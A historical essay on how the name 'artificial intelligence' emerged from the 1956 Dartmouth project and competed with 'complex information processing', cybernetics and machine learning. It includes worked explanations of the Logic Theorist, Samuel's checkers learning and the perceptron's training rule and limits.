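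Morison already had doubts, and the written proposal did not remove them. On 30 November he offered $7,500 for five weeks, roughly the same amount per week as the $13,500 McCarthy had requested for two months. In his letter, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, he described the subject as "this new field of mathematical models for thought". He found it challenging for the long run but still hard to grasp clearly. The foundation was very hesitant about risking a substantial sum, and he called the grant "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach".

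Morison had seen the new name but used his own description, which would have fitted cybernetics just as well. Penn, drawing on Kline, notes that Morison and Weaver were the officials who had funded Wiener's work in mathematical biology. Morison considered mathematical theories of the brain "pre-Newtonian" and wondered whether a seminar was the way to improve them. His advice to the organisers suggests that he thought he was funding brain research. He urged them to invite two psychologists, Hans-Lukas Teuber and Karl Pribram, to keep the group from speculating too wildly about how the brain might work.

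It therefore seems unlikely that the name won the grant. Morison's main complaint was that he couldn't see the field clearly, so the name apparently hadn't clarified it for him. The foundation filed its papers on the grant under "Artificial Intelligence – (Computers)", but this is weak evidence that the name influenced the decision. Shannon's reputation and the foundation's earlier support for Wiener are more plausible reasons. Penn adds a political one, arguing that foundations like Rockefeller wanted academics on America's side against the Soviet Union. This may help explain why Rockefeller backed risky research at all, but the worries that Weaver and Morison recorded were scientific.

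Nobody knows whether Morison would have given the same $7,500 if the proposal had been titled "automata studies". He might have given less, since the name "artificial intelligence" at least distinguished the project from work the foundation was already funding.

### Eight weeks at Dartmouth

McCarthy had modelled the project on the military's summer studies of defence problems, in which a group worked full time on one question, so he needed everybody there at once. But he recalled that Rockefeller's answer came in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. In 2011 he also blamed the size of the grant, saying it was nowhere near enough, though in 1987 he had doubted that the project spent the whole $7,500. Both could be true if the people he most wanted to pay had other commitments, but the late answer probably did more harm than the small sum.

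The meeting ran from about 18 June to 17 August 1956 on the top floor of Dartmouth's mathematics building. The best record is the notebooks of Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher from New York whom Minsky had recommended partly because he wrote everything down. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, used them for her history, which she calls a "Ray's eye view". Solomonoff listed twenty attendees, including himself. Only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for all eight weeks, and many others came for a day or less. Trenchard More, a student whom Rochester sent in his place for three weeks, recorded attendance. From 23 to 27 July, he counted five, seven, four, five and three people.

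In March, Minsky predicted that by the start of the project the participants would all have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters". One afternoon during the project, they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary.

On 23 July Ashby talked about his homeostat, an electrical device that was about as pure an example of cybernetics as anyone had built. It had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that stayed in the centre while the system was stable. When a disturbance drove a needle to its stop, the machine kept changing some of its own connections until the needles returned to the centre. More and Solomonoff wrote down two problems. The homeostat had no memory of earlier solutions, so after learning to handle situation A and then situation B, it took as long to relearn A as it had the first time. The time it needed also rose exponentially with the number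 of units. If each unit had ten possible settings, four units would have 10,000 combinations and eight would have 100 million.

According to Solomonoff's notes, McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up the search. Ashby felt the same but had fewer ideas about it. The two used different names for their work but agreed on the main difficulty, which was also the fourth topic in the proposal.

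McCarthy had told Morison that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations. On 7 August, with ten days left, he was still looking for a joint project and suggested chess. Solomonoff recorded the responses. Selfridge didn't think much of chess but would go along with it, Samuel thought checkers would do as well, and Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted to work on geometry. The group never found a joint project, and McCarthy wrote in 1987 that "there was no real joint work".

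Newell and Simon, who were furthest ahead, stayed at Dartmouth for only a few days. In 1987, McCarthy listed only them and Samuel as having results from programs. His review adds Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program. Both lists leave out Rochester, whose nerve-net simulations had begun before the proposal went in and led to a paper in September 1956. McCarthy may have forgotten them. But by the time he wrote, AI had meant mostly symbolic programs for many years, and he may no longer have thought of a simulated nerve net as an AI program.

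### What came out of the summer

The results that participants could trace to Dartmouth came from conversations between two or three people. Minsky suggested that a program for proving theorems in geometry should check a diagram first. If a step requires two angles to be equal and they are plainly unequal in the diagram, the program can drop that step without trying to prove it. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry program by 1959. McCarthy learned from Newell and Simon how to store data as lists that can grow and nest inside each other. He disliked their programming language, though, so he designed his own, Lisp, in 1958.

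McCarthy also gave Ray Solomonoff an idea, almost by accident. Solomonoff had asked how to predict the next symbol in a long sequence describing events in the world. The next day, McCarthy suggested that if Solomonoff opened a door in an old house and found a computer printing exactly that sequence, he would bet that the next symbol it printed would be right. Solomonoff later built a mathematical theory on this idea. It considers the programs that could have printed the sequence so far and gives the most weight to the shortest.

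Minsky arrived as a specialist in neural networks and left more interested in symbols. Much later, he said that Solomonoff's paper on learning with symbols had "completely replaced" his older approach, though he may have been generous, since he was paying tribute to a dead friend. If he was right, one of the four men who had included neural networks under the name "artificial intelligence" gave them up because he found a technique he liked better, and not because of the name, which covered both.

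Any meeting of the same people might have had these results, whatever its title. Penn reports that Kline, drawing on archival work, plays down the meeting's role in launching AI because the organisers got about half the money, people dropped out and the research went in too many directions. Ray Solomonoff wrote at the time that the project "wasn't very suggestive", and listed among its benefits that he had learned how poor most thinking in the field was.

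The name made some headway during the summer. Minsky called a paper of July 1956 "A Framework for Artificial Intelligence", and in August Solomonoff was writing both "T.M.", for thinking machine, and "the art. int. problem". But McCorduck reports that many of the participants balked at the term, and McCarthy had to argue for it again. He thought the conference made his phrase the dominant one. Publications can't have been the reason, because the conference had none of its own. McCarthy planned to present several of its reports at an engineers' symposium on information theory that September, but he missed a deadline. He gave a talk there about the summer, but it was left out of the printed proceedings. The proceedings did include two papers by Dartmouth participants, one on Newell and Simon's logic program and the other on Rochester's simulated neurons.

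## Complex information processing and the spread of the name "artificial intelligence", 1956 to 1970

Newell and Simon's paper in the September 1956 proceedings had the subtitle "A Complex Information Processing System". The RAND version, *The Logic Theory Machine*, described the program as part of a wider effort to understand such systems by specifying many of them, building them and studying how they behave. The term "complex information processing" did not mention machines, and Newell and Simon meant it to cover people too, since they held that both people and computers solve problems by manipulating symbols.

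The name suited Simon, who had trained in political science and economics and taught in the business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Penn's doctoral thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, traces Simon's computer work back to management science. Newell joined Simon in Pittsburgh and in 1957 completed a dissertation called "Information Processing: A New Technique for the Behavioral Sciences". The National Research Council counts it as Carnegie's first doctoral dissertation in AI, although its title places it in the behavioral sciences.

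### How the Logic Theorist worked

Newell and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to *Allen Newell*, a memorial essay from the National Academies Press. They first worked through its steps on paper, and Shaw then helped them get it running on a RAND computer. The program was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

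The theorems are about statements joined by "or", "not" and "implies". The letter *p* can stand for any statement, and "A implies B" is shorthand for "not-A or B". One way to find a proof is to start from the axioms and derive everything that follows from them until the theorem turns up. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the joke about monkeys at typewriters who eventually reproduce all the museum's books. The Logic Theorist instead worked backwards from the theorem, searching for an axiom or proven theorem that would yield it.

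It tried substitution first. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would become the goal once it had replaced some letters and applied the definition of "implies". For example, the theorem (*p* implies not-*p*) implies not-*p* means that a statement that implies its own denial is false. The proof has three lines:

1. (A or A) implies A. This is an axiom.
2. (not-*p* or not-*p*) implies not-*p*. This is the axiom with not-*p* in place of A.
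3. (*p* implies not-*p*) implies not-*p*. By the definition, "not-*p* or not-*p*" is the same as "*p* implies not-*p*".

If substitution failed, the program could try detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and made A its new goal. Suppose the goal is "*p* or not-*p*". Another axiom is that (X or Y) implies (Y or X). Substituting not-*p* for X and *p* for Y gives "(not-*p* or *p*) implies (*p* or not-*p*)", so the program only has to prove "not-*p* or *p*", which by the definition is the same as "*p* implies *p*".

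To prove by chaining that A implies C, the program looked for a known statement that A implies some B, then tried to prove that B implies C. For the goal "*p* implies *p*", a third axiom gives "*p* implies (*p* or *p*)". That leaves "(*p* or *p*) implies *p*", which is the axiom from the three-line proof. The program could also start with a known statement that some B implies C, then try to prove that A implies B.

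Heuristics save more work in longer searches. If ten known statements look usable at every step and the program drops seven of them, it has 243 paths to search after five steps instead of 100,000. The Logic Theorist skipped statements whose shape didn't match the goal's, which it judged by counting features such as the different letters in an expression and the places they filled. The axiom and theorem in the three-line proof each have a single letter, in two places on the left and one on the right, so the axiom passes this test.

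This kind of test can also reject a useful step. Substituting "*p* or *q*" for A in the same axiom gives a valid theorem with two letters in six places, and a program that required matching counts would miss it. Newell and Simon accepted this risk. They contrasted their heuristics, which they said resembled methods observed in people, with the systematic algorithms that programmers ordinarily used.

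They gave the program the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, in the book's order, and it proved 38 of them. The order helped because Whitehead and Russell had arranged the theorems so that many follow easily from the ones just before, but nobody had specified which steps the program should take.

### Simulating people or getting the job done

*Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, a 1958 report by Newell and Simon, used "simulate" to mean getting a computer to accept the same inputs as a person in a laboratory and produce roughly the same outputs. On this view, a program is a theory of how people think, and the theory can be wrong even if the program solves every problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) planned to test the theory by predicting general features of human problem solving and comparing them with what psychologists had already described. They admitted that the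 available data didn't allow a more detailed test. This was a weak check because many different programs could share the same general features.

McCarthy and Minsky wanted machines to solve problems "usually considered to require intelligence", as they put it in their MIT group's first progress report, *Artificial Intelligence*. They planned to program the necessary abstractions directly rather than simulate "hypothetical physiological structures". In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that Newell and Simon were the only participants at Dartmouth who studied human behaviour. He saw AI as a branch of computer science and thought Newell and Simon worked in both AI and psychology.

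A program could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM computer with a systematic algorithm for the kind of logic the Logic Theorist worked on, and it proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in a few minutes of computing. Wang's program was clearly better at proving theorems, but it was no use as a theory of how a student finds a proof. Later theorem provers should have been called AI by McCarthy's standard. Haigh reports that they were also far more capable than the Logic Theorist, but that they were not presented as models of human thought and did not carry the AI brand.

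In practice, the two groups had a lot in common. Newell and Simon didn't simulate physiology either, and both groups wrote programs that used heuristics to search among symbols. The MIT group's statement of purpose excluded neural networks much more clearly than the work at Carnegie.

Minsky even joined the staff of a 1958 summer institute that Newell and Simon directed under the name "simulation of cognitive processes". The Social Science Research Council organised it with a Ford Foundation grant, and RAND provided rooms and a computer. The 20 participants, 17 psychologists and three sociologists, came from a much larger group of able applicants. They learned the programming language behind the Logic Theorist. The first team to get a program running simulated how a person guesses in an experiment with two choices, and another wrote a "Belief Dilemma Resolver". So the Carnegie group could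 attract money and recruits without calling its subject artificial intelligence.

### Why Newell and Simon kept their name

Simon (1996) explained his preference in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in a chapter based on a 1968 lecture at MIT. His dictionary listed "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" among the synonyms for "artificial". He said he was not responsible for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which he thought someone at MIT had coined, and that his own group preferred "complex information processing" or "simulation of cognitive processes". But he saw that "simulate" had the same problem, since the dictionary also defined it as pretending.

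Newell and Simon probably felt little pressure to change their terminology. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of their work until the early 1960s, and they taught at a business school. According to The Science Bookstore's *an early and full computing bibliography by a computing pioneer 1954* (2017), the reading list for Newell's 1960 course on "Complex Information Processing" had 191 items. Five years later, they still used similar wording in the title of their paper *Simulation of Human Processing of Information* (Newell and Simon, 1965).

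Newell and Simon used the cautious name "complex information processing", but they still made bold predictions. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

### Two other names

In November 1958 the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, near London, held a four-day symposium called "Mechanisation of Thought Processes". Haigh credits it with stimulating British research. McCarthy spoke on "Programs with common sense" and Minsky on "Some methods of artificial intelligence and heuristic programming". Selfridge presented Pandemonium, a scheme for learning to recognise patterns. The symposium's title was at least as bold as McCarthy's phrase and covered as much, so boldness and breadth alone can't explain why "artificial intelligence" became the field's name.

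Minsky's "heuristic programming" described a technique, and people on both sides used it. When Stefferud (1963) rewrote the Logic Theorist for RAND as a teaching aid, he called it "A Model Heuristic Program", and Newell used "heuristic programming" in the title of a 1967 paper. But the phrase would have been too narrow as a name for the whole field, because it left out neural networks and any program that used an algorithm with guaranteed results.

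### The MIT project

The National Research Council dates the MIT Artificial Intelligence Project to September 1957 in one passage and to 1958 in another. McCarthy recalled asking for the project in spring 1958, and the surviving memos fit the later date. The Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* lists a December 1957 proposal by McCarthy as a memo of MIT's Computation Center. Memo No. 1 of the "Artificial Intelligence Project" followed in September 1958.

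Much of the project's work was on better ways to give a computer instructions, because writing a program to test a heuristic took too long. One plan was the "advice taker", which would accept commands as well as facts stated in declarative sentences. The other main effort was Lisp. A year later, in another report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the group said that a program translated by its new Lisp compiler had finished in 0.6 minutes a calculation that the older method had not finished in 30. In the same report, the group described a program that solved simple integrals and said that "a syndicate of sophomores" had taken over the chess program.

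At MIT, "artificial intelligence" covered a programming language and a theory of computation as well as game-playing programs. Researchers who came to work on any of these joined a group with that name.

### ARPA's money

Far more money came from ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, whose title was closer to Newell and Simon's phrase than to McCarthy's. In June 1961 the Pentagon gave ARPA the job of improving command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and direct forces. The office grew out of a November 1961 study that, according to Kita (2003) in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, recommended basic research on "such complex processes as pattern perception", concept formation, problem solving, learning and decision making. Several of these subjects were in the Dartmouth proposal, but the recommendation did not use the words "artificial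 intelligence".

Licklider, the office's first head, used the term in the title of a paper for a November 1962 congress, "Artificial Intelligence, Military Intelligence, and Command and Control". But his priority was time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Kita finds that eight of the first nine organisations the office funded in 1963 were connected with time-sharing, although the 1961 study had never mentioned it. Licklider wanted a network of "thinking centers" that would combine the functions of libraries with computers people could work with directly. He had earlier listed AI as one of five areas when planning research on future libraries at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

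This helped McCarthy, an early advocate of time-sharing who had worked with Licklider on the firm's experimental system. It also helps explain why MIT's AI money came through Project MAC, a time-sharing project. In his review, McCarthy credited AI's good fortune to Licklider and to ARPA's having new money just when researchers were ready to ask for it. He thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its leaders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and other established scientists first.

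ARPA was just as generous to Carnegie. Newell said that nothing like its support "had been in our wildest imaginings". The agency funded both groups, so their choice of name can hardly have determined who got the first grants.

The name "artificial intelligence" had more chance to influence research as funding created new institutions. McCarthy moved to Stanford in about 1962 and started an AI project there. In 1965 ARPA increased Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects, and the next year the project became the Stanford AI Lab. The nearby Stanford Research Institute opened an Artificial Intelligence Center in 1966. Its stated aim was to develop "automatons" that could gather information in a hostile environment, so an older word remained in use at an organisation with the newer name. At Carnegie, Newell and Simon helped to found a computer science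 department in 1965.

### The anthology and the courses

In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum, who had studied under Simon, and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, a standard collection of papers for students of a field that had no textbooks. Its first part was titled "Artificial Intelligence" and its second "Simulation of Cognitive Processes". The first part included a paper on the Logic Theorist, so Newell and Simon's best-known program appeared under the name they had avoided. The editors put a paper on its successor, the General Problem Solver, in the second part.

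The anthology also included Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". Mitchell describes it in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* as a status report on the field's first four years. Penn argues in his thesis that Minsky's paper set an initial research agenda for the next two decades and hid how much AI had borrowed from other fields. Minsky compiled the book's long bibliography too. Haigh thinks these choices must have had an outsized influence on courses at universities with less experienced teachers, who had little else to work from.

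The name "artificial intelligence" came at a good time because computing was only then becoming a university subject. In 1958, readers of a computing journal were still suggesting names for their profession, including "synnoetics" and "comptology". When computer science departments opened in the 1960s, AI became one of their most prestigious subfields, and enrolment at the ARPA-funded centres grew rapidly. Students who arrived then met "artificial intelligence" as the name of a laboratory, a course and part of a book. "Complex information processing" had a strong base at one university and at RAND. By the end of the decade, Simon thought that "artificial intelligence" was probably here to stay, and that it would be easier to "cleanse" the phrase than to do without it.

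### Did the groups that resisted contribute little?

In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy claimed that those who held out longest against the name "didn't contribute much to the subject". He named none of them, so the claim is hard to test. If he meant Carnegie and RAND, he was wrong, because Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote the first widely recognised AI program, and Lisp built on their idea of lists. In the same memoir he called Newell the "first computer-based AI professional", so he may have thought that Carnegie accepted the name too early to count as a hold-out.

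IBM fits the claim better. McCarthy wrote that the company became intolerant of AI in 1959, and the National Research Council describes an internal report from about 1960 that opposed broad support for the subject. Before that, Samuel had worked on checkers and Gelernter on geometry at IBM. But IBM turned against much of the research as well as the name, so we can't tell from its later record what a change of name would have done. Researchers at Edinburgh called their subject "machine intelligence" and went on to build a robot that combined several abilities.

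The claim is also partly circular, because historians who leave out work that its makers called something else will find that people outside AI contributed little to AI. Haigh points out, for example, that George Dantzig's linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, was widely useful for systems too complex to search in full, yet was never called AI.

### How cybernetics lost ground

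American cybernetics declined as AI gained laboratories and students. Some of the damage came from quarrels involving Wiener, the field's best-known figure. In 1947 he publicly refused to share one of his wartime papers with an engineer who worked on missiles, and in the early 1950s he broke with McCulloch and Pitts, two of his most important allies. But the quarrels don't explain why McCulloch and Pitts failed to build a lasting discipline without him.

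The loss of military support came too late to explain most of the decline. Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy proceedings, opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958 and ran it largely on military grants. In 1969 Congress restricted Pentagon research to projects with a direct relation to a military function, and the laboratory closed in the mid-1970s. The restriction probably seriously harmed the laboratory, but AI already had its main centres by 1969.

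The name "cybernetics" may have hurt the field slightly, since McCarthy deliberately avoided it. He also reported that Minsky denied any influence from Wiener, though Minsky did mention McCulloch and Pitts. But Penn's thesis stresses how much of Minsky's work continued cybernetics. Some cybernetic ideas therefore survived within AI, and the word declined faster than the work. The word flourished in the Soviet Union during the same years, so the name itself was not fatal.

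Cybernetics' lack of university departments is a more convincing explanation. Penn cites the historian Andrew Pickering, who argues that the Macy conferences and their British counterpart, the Ratio Club, could not formally train students, set a stable research agenda or grant degrees. AI had no departments in 1958 either, and its founders worked in an electronics laboratory and a business school. But they had tied their research to the digital computer, and within a few years universities were hiring people to teach computer science. Researchers who worked on feedback and continuous signals mostly found jobs in electrical engineering, where their students could earn degrees without calling themselves cyberneticians.

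## Machine learning, pattern recognition and the perceptron, 1950 to 1975

Some of the engineers who stayed outside computer science were building machines that learn, and they had their own names for it. "Pattern recognition" meant sorting signals or images, such as handwritten letters, into classes. "Machine learning" meant getting a machine to improve from experience, and the name is older than "artificial intelligence". In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, the historian Mendon-Plasek finds "machine learning" in print twice in 1953, in a conference paper and in a textbook by Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London.

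### What the first learning programs were for

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who had worked on automatic gunfire during the war, wanted a machine that could cope with things its designer had not foreseen. In 1951 he discussed how it might recognise triangles. A designer could store an ideal triangle and have the machine compare every shape with it, but this might fail on triangles the designer hadn't thought of. MacKay suggested copying a blindfolded person who runs a finger along the edges. The machine would learn the sequence of movements that traces a triangle. Sequences learned for tasks such as identifying letters would then become the basic units for harder tasks, such as parsing a sentence. In an earlier report he had argued that some random noise would help such a machine, as a stray thought can give a person a bright idea, but that too much would resemble insanity.

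Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard graduate visiting Cambridge, wrote two learning programs for the university's computer. The first searched simulated shops for an article, remembered what each shop stocked, and used this on its next trip. It did only what Oettinger had told it to do, and he was more interested in the second, which took in a number, gave out a number and waited for a person to approve or disapprove. Random fluctuations made it try different responses, approval strengthened some of them, and its habits slowly faded so that it could learn new ones. Nothing in the program specified which habits it should learn. In practice it only learned to link some numbers with others, and in May 1952 Oettinger wrote in a letter that he "had hoped for better results".

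The Booths used similar examples in their textbook. They measured intelligence by the capacity for creative work, and thought its rarest form was producing ideas that nobody could deduce from known data.

Mendon-Plasek argues that these researchers wanted machines to learn so that they could handle tasks the researchers could not specify themselves. Oliver Selfridge noted in 1955 that the same handwritten mark can be the letter O in one place and a zero in another, and that only experience shows which features matter. Newell and Simon, by contrast, looked for problems they could state exactly, such as chess and proofs in logic. In *Weird A.I*, Lindquist (2026) also finds that the designers of early neural networks deliberately made room for intuition and nonrational thought.

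This was a real difference in aims, but it doesn't show that machine learning was already a separate field in 1953. MacKay, Oettinger and the Booths all soon became better known for other work. Researchers in AI, cybernetics and pattern recognition also read each other's papers and went to the same conferences, and Selfridge was at Dartmouth. They even shared a patron, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver provided the scholarship that took MacKay to more than 120 American laboratories in 1951, and four years later he doubted McCarthy's request.

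### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM is often credited with coining "machine learning" in 1959, six years after the Booths used it. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* used the name for programming a computer to behave in a way that would be called learning in a human or an animal. This covered neural networks, which he thought might one day learn almost anything but were a long way from practical use. He instead wrote a highly organised program that could learn one particular thing. His aim was more practical than MacKay's. He hoped that learning would eventually save programmers much of the work of specifying every method in minute detail.

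Nobody knew a method that guaranteed a win or a draw at checkers, and exploring every line of play would have meant considering about 10⁴⁰ moves. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆

Each *x* is the difference between the two sides on some feature, such as mobility (how freely their pieces can move), and each *w* is that feature's weight. If the machine is 3 ahead on mobility (weight 4) and 2 behind on control of the centre (weight 1), these two features add 12 − 2 = 10 to the score. A separate term counts the pieces, with two kings worth three ordinary men.

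The program valued each move by the worst position for the machine that the opponent could choose in reply, because the opponent would not help it reach the position with the highest score. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +20 and −7 to the machine, and move B between +4 and +3. The program values A at −7 and B at +3, so it plays B. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20.

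Samuel also used this look-ahead to correct the weights, because a score based on later positions is more reliable than the formula's score for the current one. Suppose the formula scores a position at 10, and at the machine's next turn the look-ahead gives 16. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +6. The formula's score was too low, so the features that counted in the machine's favour probably deserved more weight and the others less. Because one move is weak evidence, the program kept a running record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution matched the sign of delta, and set the weights from these correlations. A feature whose correlation was two and a half times as large as another's got four times the weight.

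Samuel never let the program change the term that counted pieces, because that term defined the task. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

Samuel's program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor set of weights. The program also replaced features that seemed unimportant with others from a reserve list. Samuel had to write all 38 features himself because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them.

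Early versions of Samuel's program compared new scores with old ones calculated before its latest corrections, which made its learning unstable. Samuel likened the swings to those caused by long delays in a feedback loop. Wiener had described similar swings, known as hunting, in ships' steering gear.

Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program. His later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced the weighted sum with a better scoring method, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters. Wiener counted the program as cybernetics, McCarthy counted it as artificial intelligence, and Samuel called it machine learning. All three descriptions were reasonable, so the technique did not determine which field it belonged to.

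### How the perceptron learned

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, took the approach that Samuel had put aside. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron, a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Rosenblatt's team wired each association unit at random to up to 40 sensors, and the unit switched on if the total of their signals reached its threshold. These connections were fixed, and only those from the association units to the outputs could change. Electric motors adjusted the strengths of those connections by turning dials.

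For inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each either 0 or 1, an output unit gives 1 if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ θ

where each *w* is the weight, or strength, of a connection and θ is the threshold. Otherwise it gives 0. A trainer shows the machine examples with known answers. If the output is right, nothing changes. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the weight of every active input goes up by a fixed amount η. If it is 1 and should be 0, those weights go down by η. With *t* for the correct output and *o* for the actual one, the rule is:

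new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ + η(*t* − *o*)*x*ᵢ

The same rule, with its sign reversed, can train the threshold, which falls when the output should have been 1 and rises when it should have been 0.

For example, a unit can learn "or", which is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, and η is 1.

| Inputs | Sum | Threshold | Output | Correct output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
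| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | θ rises to 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₂ rises to 1, θ falls to 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | θ rises to 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ rises to 1, θ falls to 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | θ rises to 1 |

Both weights and the threshold are now 1, and the unit gets all four cases right. In 1960 Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights solves a problem, the rule will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, later his best-known critic, didn't believe this at first, and afterwards admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

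The guarantee is worth nothing if no solution exists. "Exclusive or", usually written XOR, is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To compute it, a unit would have to meet four conditions:

1. For inputs 0, 0 the output is 0, so 0 < θ.
2. For inputs 1, 0 the output is 1, so *w*₁ ≥ θ.
3. For inputs 0, 1 the output is 1, so *w*₂ ≥ θ.
4. For inputs 1, 1 the output is 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < θ.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum is greater than θ, which contradicts condition 4. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find them.

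An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem if it switches on only when both inputs are 1 and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With both input weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, inputs 1, 1 then produce a sum of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is correctly 0. Rosenblatt's association units could do this if the random wiring happened to provide the right one. Researchers understood this by 1961, but they lacked a reliable rule for training the connections further back, because the examples give the correct answer for the output but not for the units in between.

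### The Navy's thinking machine

The Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron and announced it with Rosenblatt in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer. Given 100 squares, some on the left of its field of view and some on the right, the simulation identified the correct side 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also reported that later versions would identify people, call them by name and instantly translate speech from one language to another.

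The demonstration fell far short of that. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, not by their shape. It could learn to tell left from right, but it could not have learned to tell squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side.

Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and one Oklahoma headline called the machine a Frankenstein monster. But he had himself written in 1959 that it was "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that both the Navy and the laboratory welcomed the publicity, since a government office needs public support. These promises were at least as extravagant as any that came out of Dartmouth, and the inventor's large goal and the sponsor's need to defend a budget were enough to produce them without the name "artificial intelligence".

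The Navy supported both neural networks and AI. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that the Office of Naval Research also supported Minsky's early work at MIT.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in New York, and conference audiences enjoyed watching them argue. In the early 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert began a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do, published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the research. He and Minsky thought that research on neural networks wasted money and effort that could have gone elsewhere.

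Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons in which each association unit receives signals from only a small part of the image, because a unit connected to every point could do the whole computation by itself. One problem they studied was parity, or deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. With two points, this is XOR. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives a signal from every point, however large the image.

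Another problem was connectedness, or deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert used four long drawings that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. Suppose no association unit is wide enough to take input from both ends. The output unit's sum must be below the threshold for the first drawing, and each change alone must raise it to the threshold or above. Since the two changes affect different units, making both raises the sum further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. This is the XOR contradiction in another form. Without a limit on the width of its units, a perceptron can get the answer right, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points some units would have to take input from many hundreds of points each.

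Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. It can test connectedness by starting at one black point, marking every black point joined to it, and checking whether any remain unmarked.

These proofs are correct, but they apply to perceptrons with a single layer of trainable connections. Minsky and Papert judged that extending the perceptron to more layers would probably be fruitless, but they did not prove that such networks could never learn. Rosenblatt had been open about many of the perceptron's limits. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, and he called the difficulty of separating a figure from its background one of the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

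### Why neural networks lost support

Two of the three main American neural network projects had changed direction by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* came out. These dates don't fit the common story that the book killed research on neural networks.

At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff developed their own training rule in 1960. It corrected each weight in proportion to the size of the error, whereas Rosenblatt's rule always changed the weights by the same amount. Widrow's group tried for years to extend it to several layers. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the rule for a single unit worked very well in antennas that filtered out jamming, and other engineers used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines, so Widrow turned to engineering uses. Once neural networks were unpopular, he also changed what the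 name of his device, "Adaline", stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element". The unit and its inventor stayed the same, so this is close to a pure change of name. Olazaran calls it a tactical move, and it suggests that the word "neuron" had become a liability. But Widrow said he left the field because he had failed with several layers, and the rule prospered because it solved engineers' problems.

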